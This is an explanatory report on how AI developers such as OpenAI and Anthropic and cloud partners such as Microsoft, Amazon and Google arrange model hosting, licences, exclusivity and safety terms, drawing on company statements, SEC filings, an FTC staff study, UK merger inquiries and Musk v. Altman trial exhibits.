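# How AI developers and their cloud partners govern the sharing and deployment of models

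## How a model reaches customers through a cloud company

AI developers train large AI models and make the first decision about whether to release them. Two of the best known are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both sell access to their models directly and through cloud partners such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which rent out computing power and serve the models to their own customers. The cloud partners also build rival models and often invest in the developers. Contracts, most of them confidential, specify which models a partner may serve, to whom, and under whose safety conditions.

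A trained model is a large collection of numbers called weights. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model, with or without the developer's filters. Developers give some weights away. Google Cloud's *OpenAI models*, for example, lists gpt-oss 20B, which OpenAI released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI and Anthropic are more careful with their strongest models, which customers can use without receiving the weights.

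Customers get access to a model through hosting. A company, the host, keeps the model's weights on its servers and opens an API (application programming interface), an address and a set format that one program uses to send requests to another. The customer's software sends a text prompt, and the host runs the model on it, a step called inference, and sends back the answer. Because every prompt arrives at the host's servers, the host is best placed to log, filter or refuse it, and most questions about who governs a model start with who hosts it.

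A customer can buy this access from the developer (the direct route) or buy access to the same model from a cloud partner (the cloud route). The cloud route appeals to customers largely for administrative reasons. They already have an account and staff permissions with the cloud company, and have often committed to spend a certain sum there, which purchases of AI models can count toward. In April 2026 Anthropic counted more than 100,000 customers running Claude on Bedrock, Amazon's catalogue of AI models.

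"The cloud route" covers at least three arrangements. The differences show up in the case of an insurer whose software sends each incoming complaint to a model for a summary. The complaints contain names, policy numbers and occasional medical details, so the insurer has reason to ask who handles them.

### The partner runs the model as its own service

If the insurer picks an OpenAI model on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the complaint goes to Microsoft, which runs the model and returns the summary. InfoQ (2026) describes OpenAI's models on Azure as first-party products for which Microsoft runs the inference, keeps the data inside Azure, and lets customers keep processing within the European Union.

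To run the model, Microsoft needs a working copy of the weights on servers it controls. Microsoft sells the model as a first-party product, meaning as its own, so the insurer's contract is with Microsoft. Microsoft can also cut off the insurer's access, because it runs the address that receives the insurer's requests. OpenAI does not control individual requests, and if it wanted an Azure customer removed, it would have to rely on whatever rights its contract with Microsoft gives it.

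Some customers prefer the cloud company to operate the model. InfoQ quotes an engineer, Gregor Beuster, who finds that German companies approve OpenAI's models on Azure much more easily than Claude, which Anthropic operates on the same cloud. A company that already trusts Microsoft doesn't have to vet a second operator to use the OpenAI models.

### The partner hosts the developer's model in a catalogue

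Now suppose the insurer wants Claude and finds it on Bedrock, a service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* states that AWS operates the whole service, bills the customer, limits how many requests the customer may make, and is the only data processor, the legal term for a company that handles personal data on another's behalf. Anthropic also says it keeps neither prompts nor answers from Bedrock. Because AWS runs the service, a working copy of the weights must sit on machines that the cloud partner controls, as on Azure. The commercial basis differs, since Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, while Amazon offers Claude in a catalogue of models from different developers.

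The insurer's contract is with AWS. In the sign-up instructions for its own service, Anthropic warns that companies that have used Claude only through Bedrock may not yet have accepted its Commercial Terms of Service or its Usage Policy. A customer that has accepted neither is bound by Anthropic's rules on use only if AWS's terms impose them.

Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* describes a similar arrangement, in which Google operates the service, invoices the customer, sets the quotas and governs how the data is handled. Google also sets each model's retirement date, which can differ from Anthropic's, so a model may remain available on Google's cloud after Anthropic stops offering it directly, or the other way round. Google Cloud promises, on a page about open models, that it does not share prompts or responses with third parties when customers use its enterprise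 API.

This separation leaves customers with fewer features. New features reach Bedrock on Amazon's release schedule, and the Google-managed service lacks several that Anthropic sells directly, including running code and fetching web pages on the server. On both clouds, the partner can cut off the insurer's access because it runs the service and controls the quota, while Anthropic would have to act through the partner.

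### The developer runs the service and the cloud handles the account

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a third arrangement with Amazon, Claude Platform on AWS, and AWS made it generally available on 11 May (AWS, 2026). The insurer still signs in with its AWS account and gets an AWS bill, but Anthropic runs the model.

The request takes a longer route, starting when the insurer's software signs it with AWS credentials and sends it to an AWS gateway. AWS checks the account's permissions, issues a token that proves the insurer's identity, and passes the token to Anthropic. Anthropic runs the model on infrastructure that it manages and returns the summary. AWS meters the usage and bills for it monthly. The complaint leaves AWS's security boundary on its way to Anthropic, which may process it in any data centre it operates worldwide unless the insurer specifies otherwise. The only narrower option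 Anthropic lists is the United States, at a 10 per cent surcharge, which does not suit an insurer that must keep its data in Europe.

In return, the insurer gets new models on the day Anthropic releases them. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* recommends the service to companies that want every feature, and Bedrock to companies that need their data to stay with AWS.

The insurer now has terms with two companies. It accepts the AWS Customer Agreement and an Anthropic licence agreement, and then Anthropic's Commercial Terms and Usage Policy. AWS writes in its guide that the AWS Service Terms govern the service and that Anthropic's terms "also apply". The two companies describe the handling of data a little differently. AWS calls both of them independent data processors, while Anthropic says that it handles the prompts and answers and that AWS handles only the billing and identity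 data. These accounts may be compatible, but the request passes through an AWS gateway, so an insurer would do well to get written terms on who handles which data.

On this path the weights stay on infrastructure that Anthropic manages. AWS can cut off the insurer by refusing its credentials, and Anthropic can do so by refusing the insurer's requests or lowering its limits, which Anthropic manages directly. This is an inference from how the service works, because Anthropic's guide covers quotas but not who has the right to suspend a customer.

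Like Amazon, Google now sells a Claude service that Anthropic manages, alongside the one Google manages itself. Gerstenhaber (2026) announced the Anthropic-managed option in October in *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud*. Although Anthropic manages this service, it runs on Google's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two versions of Claude in Microsoft's catalogue, one hosted on Azure and the other on Anthropic's infrastructure, both operated by Anthropic. Microsoft confirms that Anthropic runs the inference, processes the data and guarantees the level of service, and Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports from Microsoft's documentation that Anthropic is also the seller.

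A developer can run its model on a cloud partner's hardware, so the location of the machines does not settle who is in charge. In that arrangement, either company could be said to hold the weights, because the partner owns the machines that store them and the developer controls the software that uses them.

### Who serves whose models

Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's models ended in April 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026) recounts that Amazon announced a day later that it would host the models. On 21 October, OpenAI announced that they were also coming to Google Cloud's catalogue.

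| Developer | Amazon (AWS) | Google Cloud | Microsoft (Azure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude | Yes; run by Amazon or by Anthropic | Yes; run by Google or by Anthropic | Yes; run by Anthropic |
| OpenAI: GPT | Yes; Amazon announced hosting in April 2026 | Private preview, opened 21 October 2026; operator not disclosed | Yes; run by Microsoft |
| Google: Gemini | No | Yes; run by Google | No |

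*The three largest US clouds and the main commercial models, December 2026. Open-weight models such as gpt-oss are left out.*

The Google entry for OpenAI is tentative. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists three models in the preview (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna), which Google bills through its marketplace with a promise not to train on customers' data. But the preview is by invitation, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) reports that participants may use it only for development and internal testing. It is also unclear which of the three paths the service follows, because neither company has disclosed who operates it from day to day (Digital Matters, *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA*, 2026). The two blanks for Gemini are based on Google's claim,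 also reported by Digital Matters, that it is the only cloud of its size to offer Gemini, Claude and GPT together.

Even when a cloud company offers a model, not every customer can use it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic opened its newest models, including the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2, to public-sector security teams that pass verification (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026). The teams use the models on AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for US government work.

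The table lists Google as both a cloud company and a developer. Google also sells its models through another company's cloud, as Anthropic does through Google Cloud. *New Regions for Google Gemini 2.5 in OCI Generative AI* (Oracle, 2026) describes Gemini models available to Oracle's customers.

### Supplier, investor, reseller and competitor

Cloud partners usually do more than resell a developer's models. Amazon supplies the chips on which Anthropic trains and runs Claude, owns part of Anthropic, resells Claude through Bedrock and builds its own models. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Amazon was investing $5 billion, on top of an earlier $8 billion, with up to $20 billion more to follow. Anthropic also committed to spending over $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Similarly, Google develops Gemini and owns roughly 14% of Anthropic, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding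 on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026).

These roles give the partner conflicting incentives. As an investor and reseller, it gains when the developer releases a strong model soon and sells it widely, but as a competitor it may gain when the developer is late. As a supplier, it also learns a good deal about the developer's plans. Staff of the FTC, the US competition and consumer protection agency, used the agency's legal powers to obtain internal documents on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. They found that cloud partners could receive the models, methods of developing them, confidential plans for chips, and figures on customers' usage and revenue. One partner called this information a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure."

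The FTC staff warned that partners could use such information to build competing products and might steer customers towards their own models. The staff presented these as risks, not as findings that any partner had done either, and the study covers the partnerships as they stood in 2023 and 2024. When a developer negotiates safety terms with its cloud partner, that partner also supplies its computing power, invests in it and competes with it, and these roles probably influence the terms.

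### What the two companies have to settle

Anyone judging an arrangement has to begin by finding out what the contract contains, which is often hard because so few are public. The companies that draw one up have seven decisions to make:

1. Which models may the partner use and sell, may it build them into its own products, and may its rivals have them too?
2. Who approves the release of a new model, and what happens when one company thinks it ready and the other does not?
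3. Which customers may use the model, for which purposes, and whose terms bind them?
4. Which safeguards (filters, account checks, monitoring for misuse) apply on the direct route and on each cloud route, and who runs them?
5. How must the partner protect any weights on its machines, and how quickly can either company withdraw a model everywhere?
6. Which company carries which legal duties, including the duty to report when something goes wrong?
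7. Do the companies need a joint body to oversee all this, and can it overrule either of them?

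## Finding out what confidential contracts say

Developers and cloud partners have five plausible reasons for keeping their contracts secret. All five can justify hiding prices or technology, but only security does much to justify hiding safety terms.

### Why the terms are secret

Prices are the obvious reason to keep these contracts confidential. If a developer sells through three competing clouds and makes a concession to one, the other two will ask for the same if they learn of it. Cloud companies have the same problem with their own customers. FTC staff reported in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) that some developers got discounts on computing well above certain advertised ones. If a cloud company published such a discount, its other large customers would soon ask for it too. This is a good reason to hide financial terms, but not to hide a clause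 that requires the partner to look for misuse, unless that clause includes a financial term, such as compensation when a safety review delays a launch.

Publishing a contract can also reveal technology. A schedule to the contract may list the models and methods that the developer hands over, and a rival could learn from the list alone. But a company can black out the schedule and publish the rest. Clauses on who approves a release or who may suspend a customer reveal nothing about how to train a model. It is harder to decide whether to publish the settings of a misuse filter, because they are both a safeguard and a piece of engineering.

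The security argument for confidentiality applies more directly to safety terms. A contract may specify where the weights are stored, which staff can access them and how the partner detects an intrusion, all of which would help a thief. Publishing the rules for abuse monitoring carries a similar risk. A customer who knows that the partner reviews only accounts above a certain volume can stay below it, and someone who can compare the checks on every route can pick the weakest. But security is a reason to withhold how a company carries out a duty, and rarely a reason to withhold that the duty exists. A thief gains little from learning that a partner must encrypt the weights or that the developer may inspect the partner's precautions, while a customer or regulator would learn a good deal.

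Competition law gives the companies another reason to keep prices, sales forecasts and launch dates from rivals. Developers and their cloud partners also compete with each other, so they risk being accused of collusion if they exchange prices or launch plans. This reason is weaker when the cloud partner already receives the developer's figures under the contract, and it hardly applies to rules about which uses of a model to forbid.

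Securities law also permits some secrecy. A company that sells shares to the US public must file its most important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an SEC rule, Item 601(b)(10)(iv), that lets the company omit information it treats as private or confidential, provided the information is not material (roughly, important to an investor's decision). The rule lets companies go public without revealing their prices to competitors. It is a poor basis for omitting safety terms, because investors would want to know if a clause let a partner stop selling a developer's main product after a safety incident.

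A company could therefore publish most of its safety terms, including who approves a release, whose usage rules bind customers and who can withdraw a model, without losing much of what confidentiality is meant to protect. These terms more likely stay secret because a confidentiality clause usually covers the whole agreement, and neither company gains much by asking for an exception.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

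Without the contract, a reader has to reconstruct it from other documents. From strongest to weakest, these are:

1. **Contracts filed with a securities regulator.** They prove the wording on a given date, except where the company has blacked it out.
2. **Court exhibits and sworn testimony.** An exhibit proves what a company wrote at the time, and testimony what a witness will swear to. The contract may have changed since.
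3. **Regulators' reports.** Officials with legal powers have read the contracts, so a reader can trust that a term exists. The report may not reveal whose contract contains it.
4. **Joint company statements.** They prove what both companies will put their names to. They are often the most recent source, but the companies choose what goes in.
5. **Press accounts from unnamed people.** On their own they prove little, though they can show what to look for in the other documents.

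A joint statement by the companies is a good place to start a search because it dates the arrangement and names the agreements behind it. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had signed "a new definitive agreement" and published a summary (OpenAI, 2025). Filings by both companies come next, since an investor may have to disclose what the developer does not, followed by regulators' reports and court records. For each term, the reader should note the date, whether the document is the contract or only describes it, and whether a later agreement has replaced the term.

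The last check matters because these deals change quickly. In early 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly said that the news did not change the terms they had already published, but Microsoft's exclusive licence ended that April.

### Stock market filings

Anthropic filed its public prospectus on 26 October 2026 as part of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. It filed a third amendment on 17 November. The next day, the SEC declared the registration effective, and Anthropic priced the shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026).

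The October filing came with 33 exhibits. According to Rijo, they include five financing agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google and the chip company Broadcom, and fourteen other contracts on matters such as staff shares, office leases, credit and a chip lease. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, including chip prices, the revenue targets that Google can attach to $30 billion of funding, and the amount of computing capacity behind Amazon's funding.

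Rijo's list of exhibits contains no contract for selling Claude through a cloud. US rules generally exempt contracts made in the ordinary course of business, unless the business substantially depends on them, and Anthropic may have relied on that exemption. Investors can read the terms on which Amazon and Google finance Anthropic, but not the agreements under which they serve its models. Later amendments are also worth checking for anyone drawing up a similar arrangement, because they may include contracts added while the SEC reviews the filing.

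The filing still helps show how much influence the partners have. Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which carry no vote except where the law requires one. Any influence Amazon or Google has over a release therefore probably comes from a contract or from Anthropic's dependence on their computers. That dependence is large. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports at least $269 billion of computing commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The total across all suppliers was $895.4 billion in an amended filing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

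The exhibits also show why filings deserve more weight than estimates. In June, Nolan reported estimates that put Amazon's percentage stake in Anthropic in the mid-to-high teens, but the exhibits cap it at 12 per cent. Amazon's convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) may be counted differently in the two figures, but only the 12 per cent figure comes from a contract.

OpenAI's prospectus is not public. The company announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and by late October Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected the share sale in 2027. A company must publish its registration statement and every confidential draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Readers will then be able to compare the drafts and see what OpenAI changed.

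Amazon's filings contain some of the terms of its deal with OpenAI. GeekWire reviewed them in early 2026, after Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon was to pay $15 billion by the end of March and could have to pay another $35 billion later. A stock market listing by OpenAI would trigger the second payment, and so would a milestone that Amazon blacked out. Amazon also blacked out the definition of a serious breach and the events that would end the commitment.

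Amazon and OpenAI signed a Joint Collaboration Agreement and a cloud services deal on the day of the investment. These agreements matter most for governance, but the filings refer to them without including their text. The filings do disclose that the $35 billion commitment lapses if the collaboration agreement ends. A dispute about how Amazon serves OpenAI's models could therefore put that commitment at risk, but outsiders can't tell what sort of dispute would be enough because the grounds for ending the agreement are unpublished.

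### The FTC's staff study

The FTC has done the most thorough outside reading of these contracts. In January 2024 it sent orders to all five companies in the three partnerships under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied documents until September 2024, and FTC staff published their findings in a January 2025 report. By then, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion into Anthropic.

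In its orders, the agency asked for every agreement, including side letters. It also asked how each company influenced the other's decisions to launch or discontinue products and to give customers access, and what restrictions one company placed on the other's freedom to set terms. None of the questions mentioned safety. The agency may well hold contracts with safety conditions, but its staff were studying competition and had no particular reason to describe those conditions.

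FTC staff found that at least one partnership lets the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gives the cloud partner advance notice of important decisions. The partners varied in how much they had used their consultation rights. Their formal control was more limited. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board but gave up the seat in 2024, saying it would still receive information and attend regular meetings. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic.

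The findings on exclusivity are the most relevant to how models reach customers. Some agreements gave the cloud partner exclusive or preferential treatment, and several restricted what the developer could share with other clouds. Others required parity, meaning that the partner's customers get the same thing as everyone else. One cloud company said it had asked for the same models and updates at the same time, the same features and prices, equal pay for its salespeople, and equal marketing. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively could not release a new model on its own service before the model launched on the partner's cloud.

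A parity term of this kind has consequences for safety that the FTC did not discuss. It can prevent a developer from releasing a model directly to customers first, where it can monitor usage most closely, and adding the cloud release once it has seen that the safeguards work. A developer that wants to stage releases this way needs an exception in the contract.

The cloud partners also received much sensitive information. Besides the models, methods and chip plans mentioned earlier, one partner saw weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. Some companies placed engineers in each other's teams, and one called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud partner had access to the answers the developer's models produced and planned to train its own models on them, a practice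 called distillation. Staff did not report whether the contract limited this.

Because the law protects trade secrets and confidential business information, staff blacked out names, figures and in places the substance of a finding. For example, the report states that one partnership gave the cloud partner input on something, but blacks out what it was. Many footnotes cite only a "Respondent Document Submission". Staff also caution that each term may not apply to every partnership, so the findings can't be combined into a single contract. The partnership with consultation rights, the one with simultaneous launches and the one in which the partner planned to distil the developer's models may be the same partnership or different ones.

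All five commissioners voted to publish the report, but they disagreed about Section 5, where staff discuss how the partnerships might affect competition. Ferguson (2025) argued in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the partnerships themselves. He advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". By contrast, the chair, Lina Khan, said in the FTC's press release that the report showed how such partnerships can lock developers in, deprive start-ups of what they need and expose sensitive information.

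Ferguson's objection is fair when applied to the predictions, since staff themselves wrote that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond the report's scope. It doesn't weaken the description of the contracts in Section 4, which he thought valuable.

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, joined the dissent and also proposed studying whether contracts between these companies contain usage terms or design requirements that change what consumers see. She worried that companies might restrict free speech in this way. Answering that question would require reading the clauses on filters and forbidden uses, which the 2024 study did not cover.

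### The UK merger inquiries

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at the same three partnerships. It asked for comments on Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, and opened investigations of Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in August 2024 and Google's that October. It closed the Amazon case because Anthropic's UK business was too small to meet the tests in merger law, and the Google case because it did not find that Google had gained material influence over Anthropic. It closed the Microsoft case in March 2025 because it concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not moved from influence to control.

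Because these were merger cases, they depended on shares, voting rights and commercial dependence, and their outcomes do not settle what either company must do about safety. The conclusion about Microsoft is useful to anyone judging that partnership because it is an official finding that a cloud partner could influence a developer's policy.

### Musk v. Altman

A lawsuit can make public documents that companies would not normally publish. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it, sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, and others over the organisation's change from a charity into a business. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. The court released exhibits including emails, text messages and a 56-paragraph statement of facts, accepted by both sides, that covers Microsoft's investments.

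One trial exhibit provided solid evidence for a figure that the press had reported. In 2025, FTC staff could write only that OpenAI's profit payments to Microsoft were "reportedly" capped at $92 billion. A January 2023 memo from Microsoft to its board, presented at the trial, gave the same figure as the target return on a $13 billion investment, according to California Insider. The target was to rise with inflation and by a further 20 per cent a year from 2025. Four 20 per cent increases, without inflation, would have taken it to about $191 billion. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the return could have been zero or negative, so the figure was never a promised payment.

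Even so, the memo proves only what the terms were in January 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement in October 2025, so the old target may no longer apply.

Other documents contain more about motives than about contract terms. In its coverage of papers unsealed in January 2026, GeekWire quotes a message that Nadella sent hours after OpenAI's launch in 2015. He had noticed Amazon's cloud business among the donors and asked whether anyone had invited Microsoft. The record also includes testimony about a model test in India, which is relevant to release approval. The lawyers chose their exhibits to argue about money, control and OpenAI's charitable purpose, so a term's absence from the trial record is weak evidence that the contract lacks it.

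The revenue split between Microsoft and OpenAI has not had the same confirmation. TechCrunch's *Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft* cites an unnamed source as saying that Microsoft passes about 20 per cent of its revenue from Bing and the Azure OpenAI Service to OpenAI. FTC staff confirmed from internal documents that partners in several of these deals share revenue, but they blacked out the details, so the 20 per cent figure still needs confirmation.

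### Known, partly known and unknown terms

| Term | Status | What the evidence shows | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes of Anthropic's strategic partners | Known | They mostly hold shares without a vote | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's computing commitments | Known | $895.4 billion in total | Rijo |
| Amazon's investment in OpenAI | Partly known | $15 billion, then up to $35 billion; one of the two triggers is blacked out | GeekWire |
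| Simultaneous launch on the cloud route | Partly known | At least one partnership required it by 2024; which one is not public | FTC |
| Consultation and advance notice | Partly known | Both exist; a black bar hides what one partner has a say in | FTC |
| Distillation by the partner | Partly known | At least one partner planned it; any contractual limits are not public | FTC |
| Microsoft's return from OpenAI | Partly known | A $92 billion target in January 2023, possibly replaced since | California Insider |
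| Revenue shares | Partly known | Several partnerships have them; the percentages come from leaks | TechCrunch |
| Grounds for ending Amazon and OpenAI's collaboration | Unknown | Amazon's filings mention the agreement but do not include it | GeekWire |
| Safety conditions in the contracts for selling Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds | Unknown | No such contract is among the October exhibits, and the FTC did not ask about safety | Rijo |

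## Deciding which models the partner may use and sell

A model licence is the part of the contract that lets a cloud partner use, host, adapt or sell a developer's models. Its drafters must decide which models it covers, whether the partner also gets the methods behind them, and whether the partner may change the models or only run them. They must also decide how long the rights last, what ends them early, and whether other companies can have the same rights.

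Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their licence so often that it illustrates most of these choices. They have never published the contract, but they published summaries of its terms in October 2025, February 2026 and April 2026. There is less evidence about the earlier years. EcomCrew's *Microsoft Weighs Legal Action Over OpenAI-AWS Deal* reports that Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $10 billion in early 2023, and that API access to OpenAI's models had to run through Azure.

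The October 2025 summary fills some of the gaps, because OpenAI listed what each company "can now" do. OpenAI could develop some products jointly with other companies, and give US national security customers API access on any cloud. Microsoft could pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, alone or with other partners. Each new permission suggests an earlier ban, but not conclusively, because the list also includes OpenAI releasing open-weight models that meet certain capability criteria, and OpenAI had already released gpt-oss that August.

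### Current, future and unreleased models

A partner that invests early is paying for models that don't exist yet, so it wants a licence to everything the developer will make. The developer would rather license models one at a time, because in 2026 it can't know what its 2031 models will be able to do, what they will cost to run, or whether it will want to sell them widely.

Licensing each model separately is safer, because the developer can hold one back without breaking the contract. But a partner that has paid billions is unlikely to accept a licence that lets the developer withhold its best models. A reasonable compromise is a licence that covers all future models but lets the partner serve each one only if it passes agreed safety tests. The licence would also limit how long the developer may sell a model directly while withholding it from the partner. Microsoft's licence runs through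 2032, so it includes models that OpenAI has yet to train. Neither company has said publicly whether OpenAI can withhold a particular model.

Contracts should have a separate clause for unreleased models. A developer may keep a model for its own staff because it is unfinished, expensive to run or dangerous. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft counted "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as research intellectual property, to which Microsoft had rights. Microsoft might therefore have access to a model that OpenAI kept from the public. The companies did not disclose whether Microsoft could only study such a model or could also use it in its business. The clause should specify which uses are allowed, because the developer most needs to control who uses the models it considers too risky to sell.

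### Finished models or research methods

The October terms separated OpenAI's research property from its other intellectual property. Research property meant the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, plus the internal models just mentioned. Microsoft had rights to it through 2030 or until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first. The research category excluded model architecture, weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning models. Microsoft kept its rights to those for longer, so it could still run OpenAI's models after it lost the right to learn how OpenAI builds new ones.

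Partners want the methods used to build the models in case the developer fails, falls behind or ends the relationship, because a partner with only finished models would be left with products that soon go out of date. The methods are worth more to the developer than any single model, and a partner that has them can become a stronger competitor.

A developer can demand that a partner delete its copy of the weights, but it cannot make the partner's engineers forget a training technique. Sharing methods also increases the number of companies that can build the most capable models. But a partner that knows how a model was trained can test it better and find the causes of its failures. The partner rarely needs the full details of the training method to do this. If the developer had to hand over test results, known weaknesses and a description of the training data, the partner would have most of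 what it needs to run the model safely.

### Running a model, adapting it and training on it

Under the narrowest licence, the partner may only run the model as the developer delivers it. A broader licence also allows fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples, for example so that it follows the conventions of a particular office product. The broadest also allows distillation, which means training another model on the original model's answers. At least one cloud partner in the FTC's study planned to do this.

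Partners want these rights because a general model rarely suits every product, and a small distilled model is much cheaper to run. Developers have commercial reasons to resist granting them, above all the right to distill, which lets a partner copy much of a model's ability without paying for the research.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, even when nobody intends it to, so the developer's tests of the original don't show that the adapted version is safe. Distillation creates a separate model that may have the original's skills without its safeguards, and a licence limited to the original doesn't cover it. A careful licence treats every adapted or distilled model above a certain ability as a new model that needs its own tests.

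Microsoft probably has permission to adapt OpenAI's models, because its right to OpenAI's fine-tuning code would be of little use otherwise. Amazon instead agreed with OpenAI in February 2026 to jointly develop custom models for Amazon's products, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*. Joint development leaves the partner less independent, but it keeps the people who know the model best involved in changing it.

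The October terms placed one limit on what Microsoft could build. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, Microsoft's models would be subject to thresholds on computing power. The companies set these well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time. They did not publish the numbers or say whether Microsoft, on reaching a threshold, would have to stop, get OpenAI's consent or only give notice.

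Computing power is convenient to write into a contract because both companies can measure it, but it is a rough guide to danger. A high threshold has no effect until the partner gets near it, and better training methods let a partner build an equally capable model with less computing. Thresholds based on what a model can do in tests would be harder to agree on but would track the risk more closely.

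### How long the rights last, and the AGI clause

A partner that builds data centres for a developer's models wants rights to those models that last long enough to recover the construction costs. The developer prefers a shorter term, after which it can ask for better conditions. A long licence also creates a safety problem, because wording agreed in 2025 may govern models released in 2032. A scheduled review of the safety terms every year or two solves most of that problem without shortening the licence.

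Most licences end on a date or after a serious breach, but Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology had an unusual condition tied to AGI. OpenAI alone could once decide that it had reached AGI, which observers saw as a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had publicly defined AGI as a system able to do most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* connects the clause to OpenAI's nonprofit mission and the idea that AGI might call for a different form of governance.

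There was a serious safety argument for such a clause. Without it, a commercial partner would automatically get the most powerful system OpenAI ever built, on terms agreed years before anyone knew what that system could do. But OpenAI decided whether it had reached AGI, and it stood to benefit most from saying it had. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too soon, and Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI planned to do so by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. The definition left room for this because people can disagree about which tasks count and how well the system has to do them.

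In October 2025 the companies kept OpenAI's power to declare AGI but required an independent expert panel to verify the declaration. They also made less depend on it. Microsoft's licence to models and products would continue through 2032 and now included models built after AGI. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft and Microsoft's access to research methods, and AGI would also end Microsoft's exclusive rights.

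The panel addressed the conflict of interest in principle, but the companies did not disclose who would appoint its members, what evidence they would see, or what would happen to Microsoft's rights while they deliberated. As described, the panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration. It could reject a premature claim, but if OpenAI made no declaration about a system that met the definition, Microsoft's exclusive rights would apparently continue.

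The only safety condition in the October summary was that Microsoft's rights to models after AGI came "with appropriate safety guardrails". Outsiders can't tell who decides what is appropriate or what happens if the two companies disagree, although their joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviews models before release, may have a role. It is also odd that the condition takes effect only after AGI, because a model that can break into computer networks needs safeguards whether or not it can do most other jobs. The full contract may contain more, but anyone copying the published wording should tie each safeguard to a specific, tested ability and name the company that decides whether the partner has met the condition.

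### Exclusivity and the dispute over Amazon

Microsoft's exclusive rights with OpenAI covered computing as well as sales. According to Tom's Hardware, Microsoft was at first OpenAI's only cloud computing supplier and later had a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, in an agreement that also contracted OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft kept its exclusive right to host OpenAI's APIs for longer.

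A cloud partner wants the exclusive right to sell a model because customers who can't get the model elsewhere will come to its cloud. According to The Next Web, exclusive sales of OpenAI's models helped Azure win business customers in 2023 and 2024. A developer that needs money and computing power may accept these terms, as OpenAI did, but it then can't reach customers who prefer another cloud, and it depends on one partner's sales staff and data centres.

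Exclusivity has mixed effects on safety. With a single cloud partner, the developer has fewer copies of its weights to protect and fewer sets of safeguards to check. But if the partner's safeguards fail, the developer has no other cloud to offer its customers, so a threat to suspend the partner isn't very credible. With several partners the threat is more credible, though each partner may be tempted to loosen its rules to win business. Overall, exclusivity is a poor safety measure, since a developer can choose to work with only one or two well-run clouds without promising any of them exclusive rights.

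Amazon's agreement on 27 February 2026 to invest in OpenAI tested the sales terms. AWS became the exclusive third-party cloud provider for Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps). Customers who bought Frontier from Amazon would use it through Bedrock, while OpenAI would serve its own Frontier customers from Azure.

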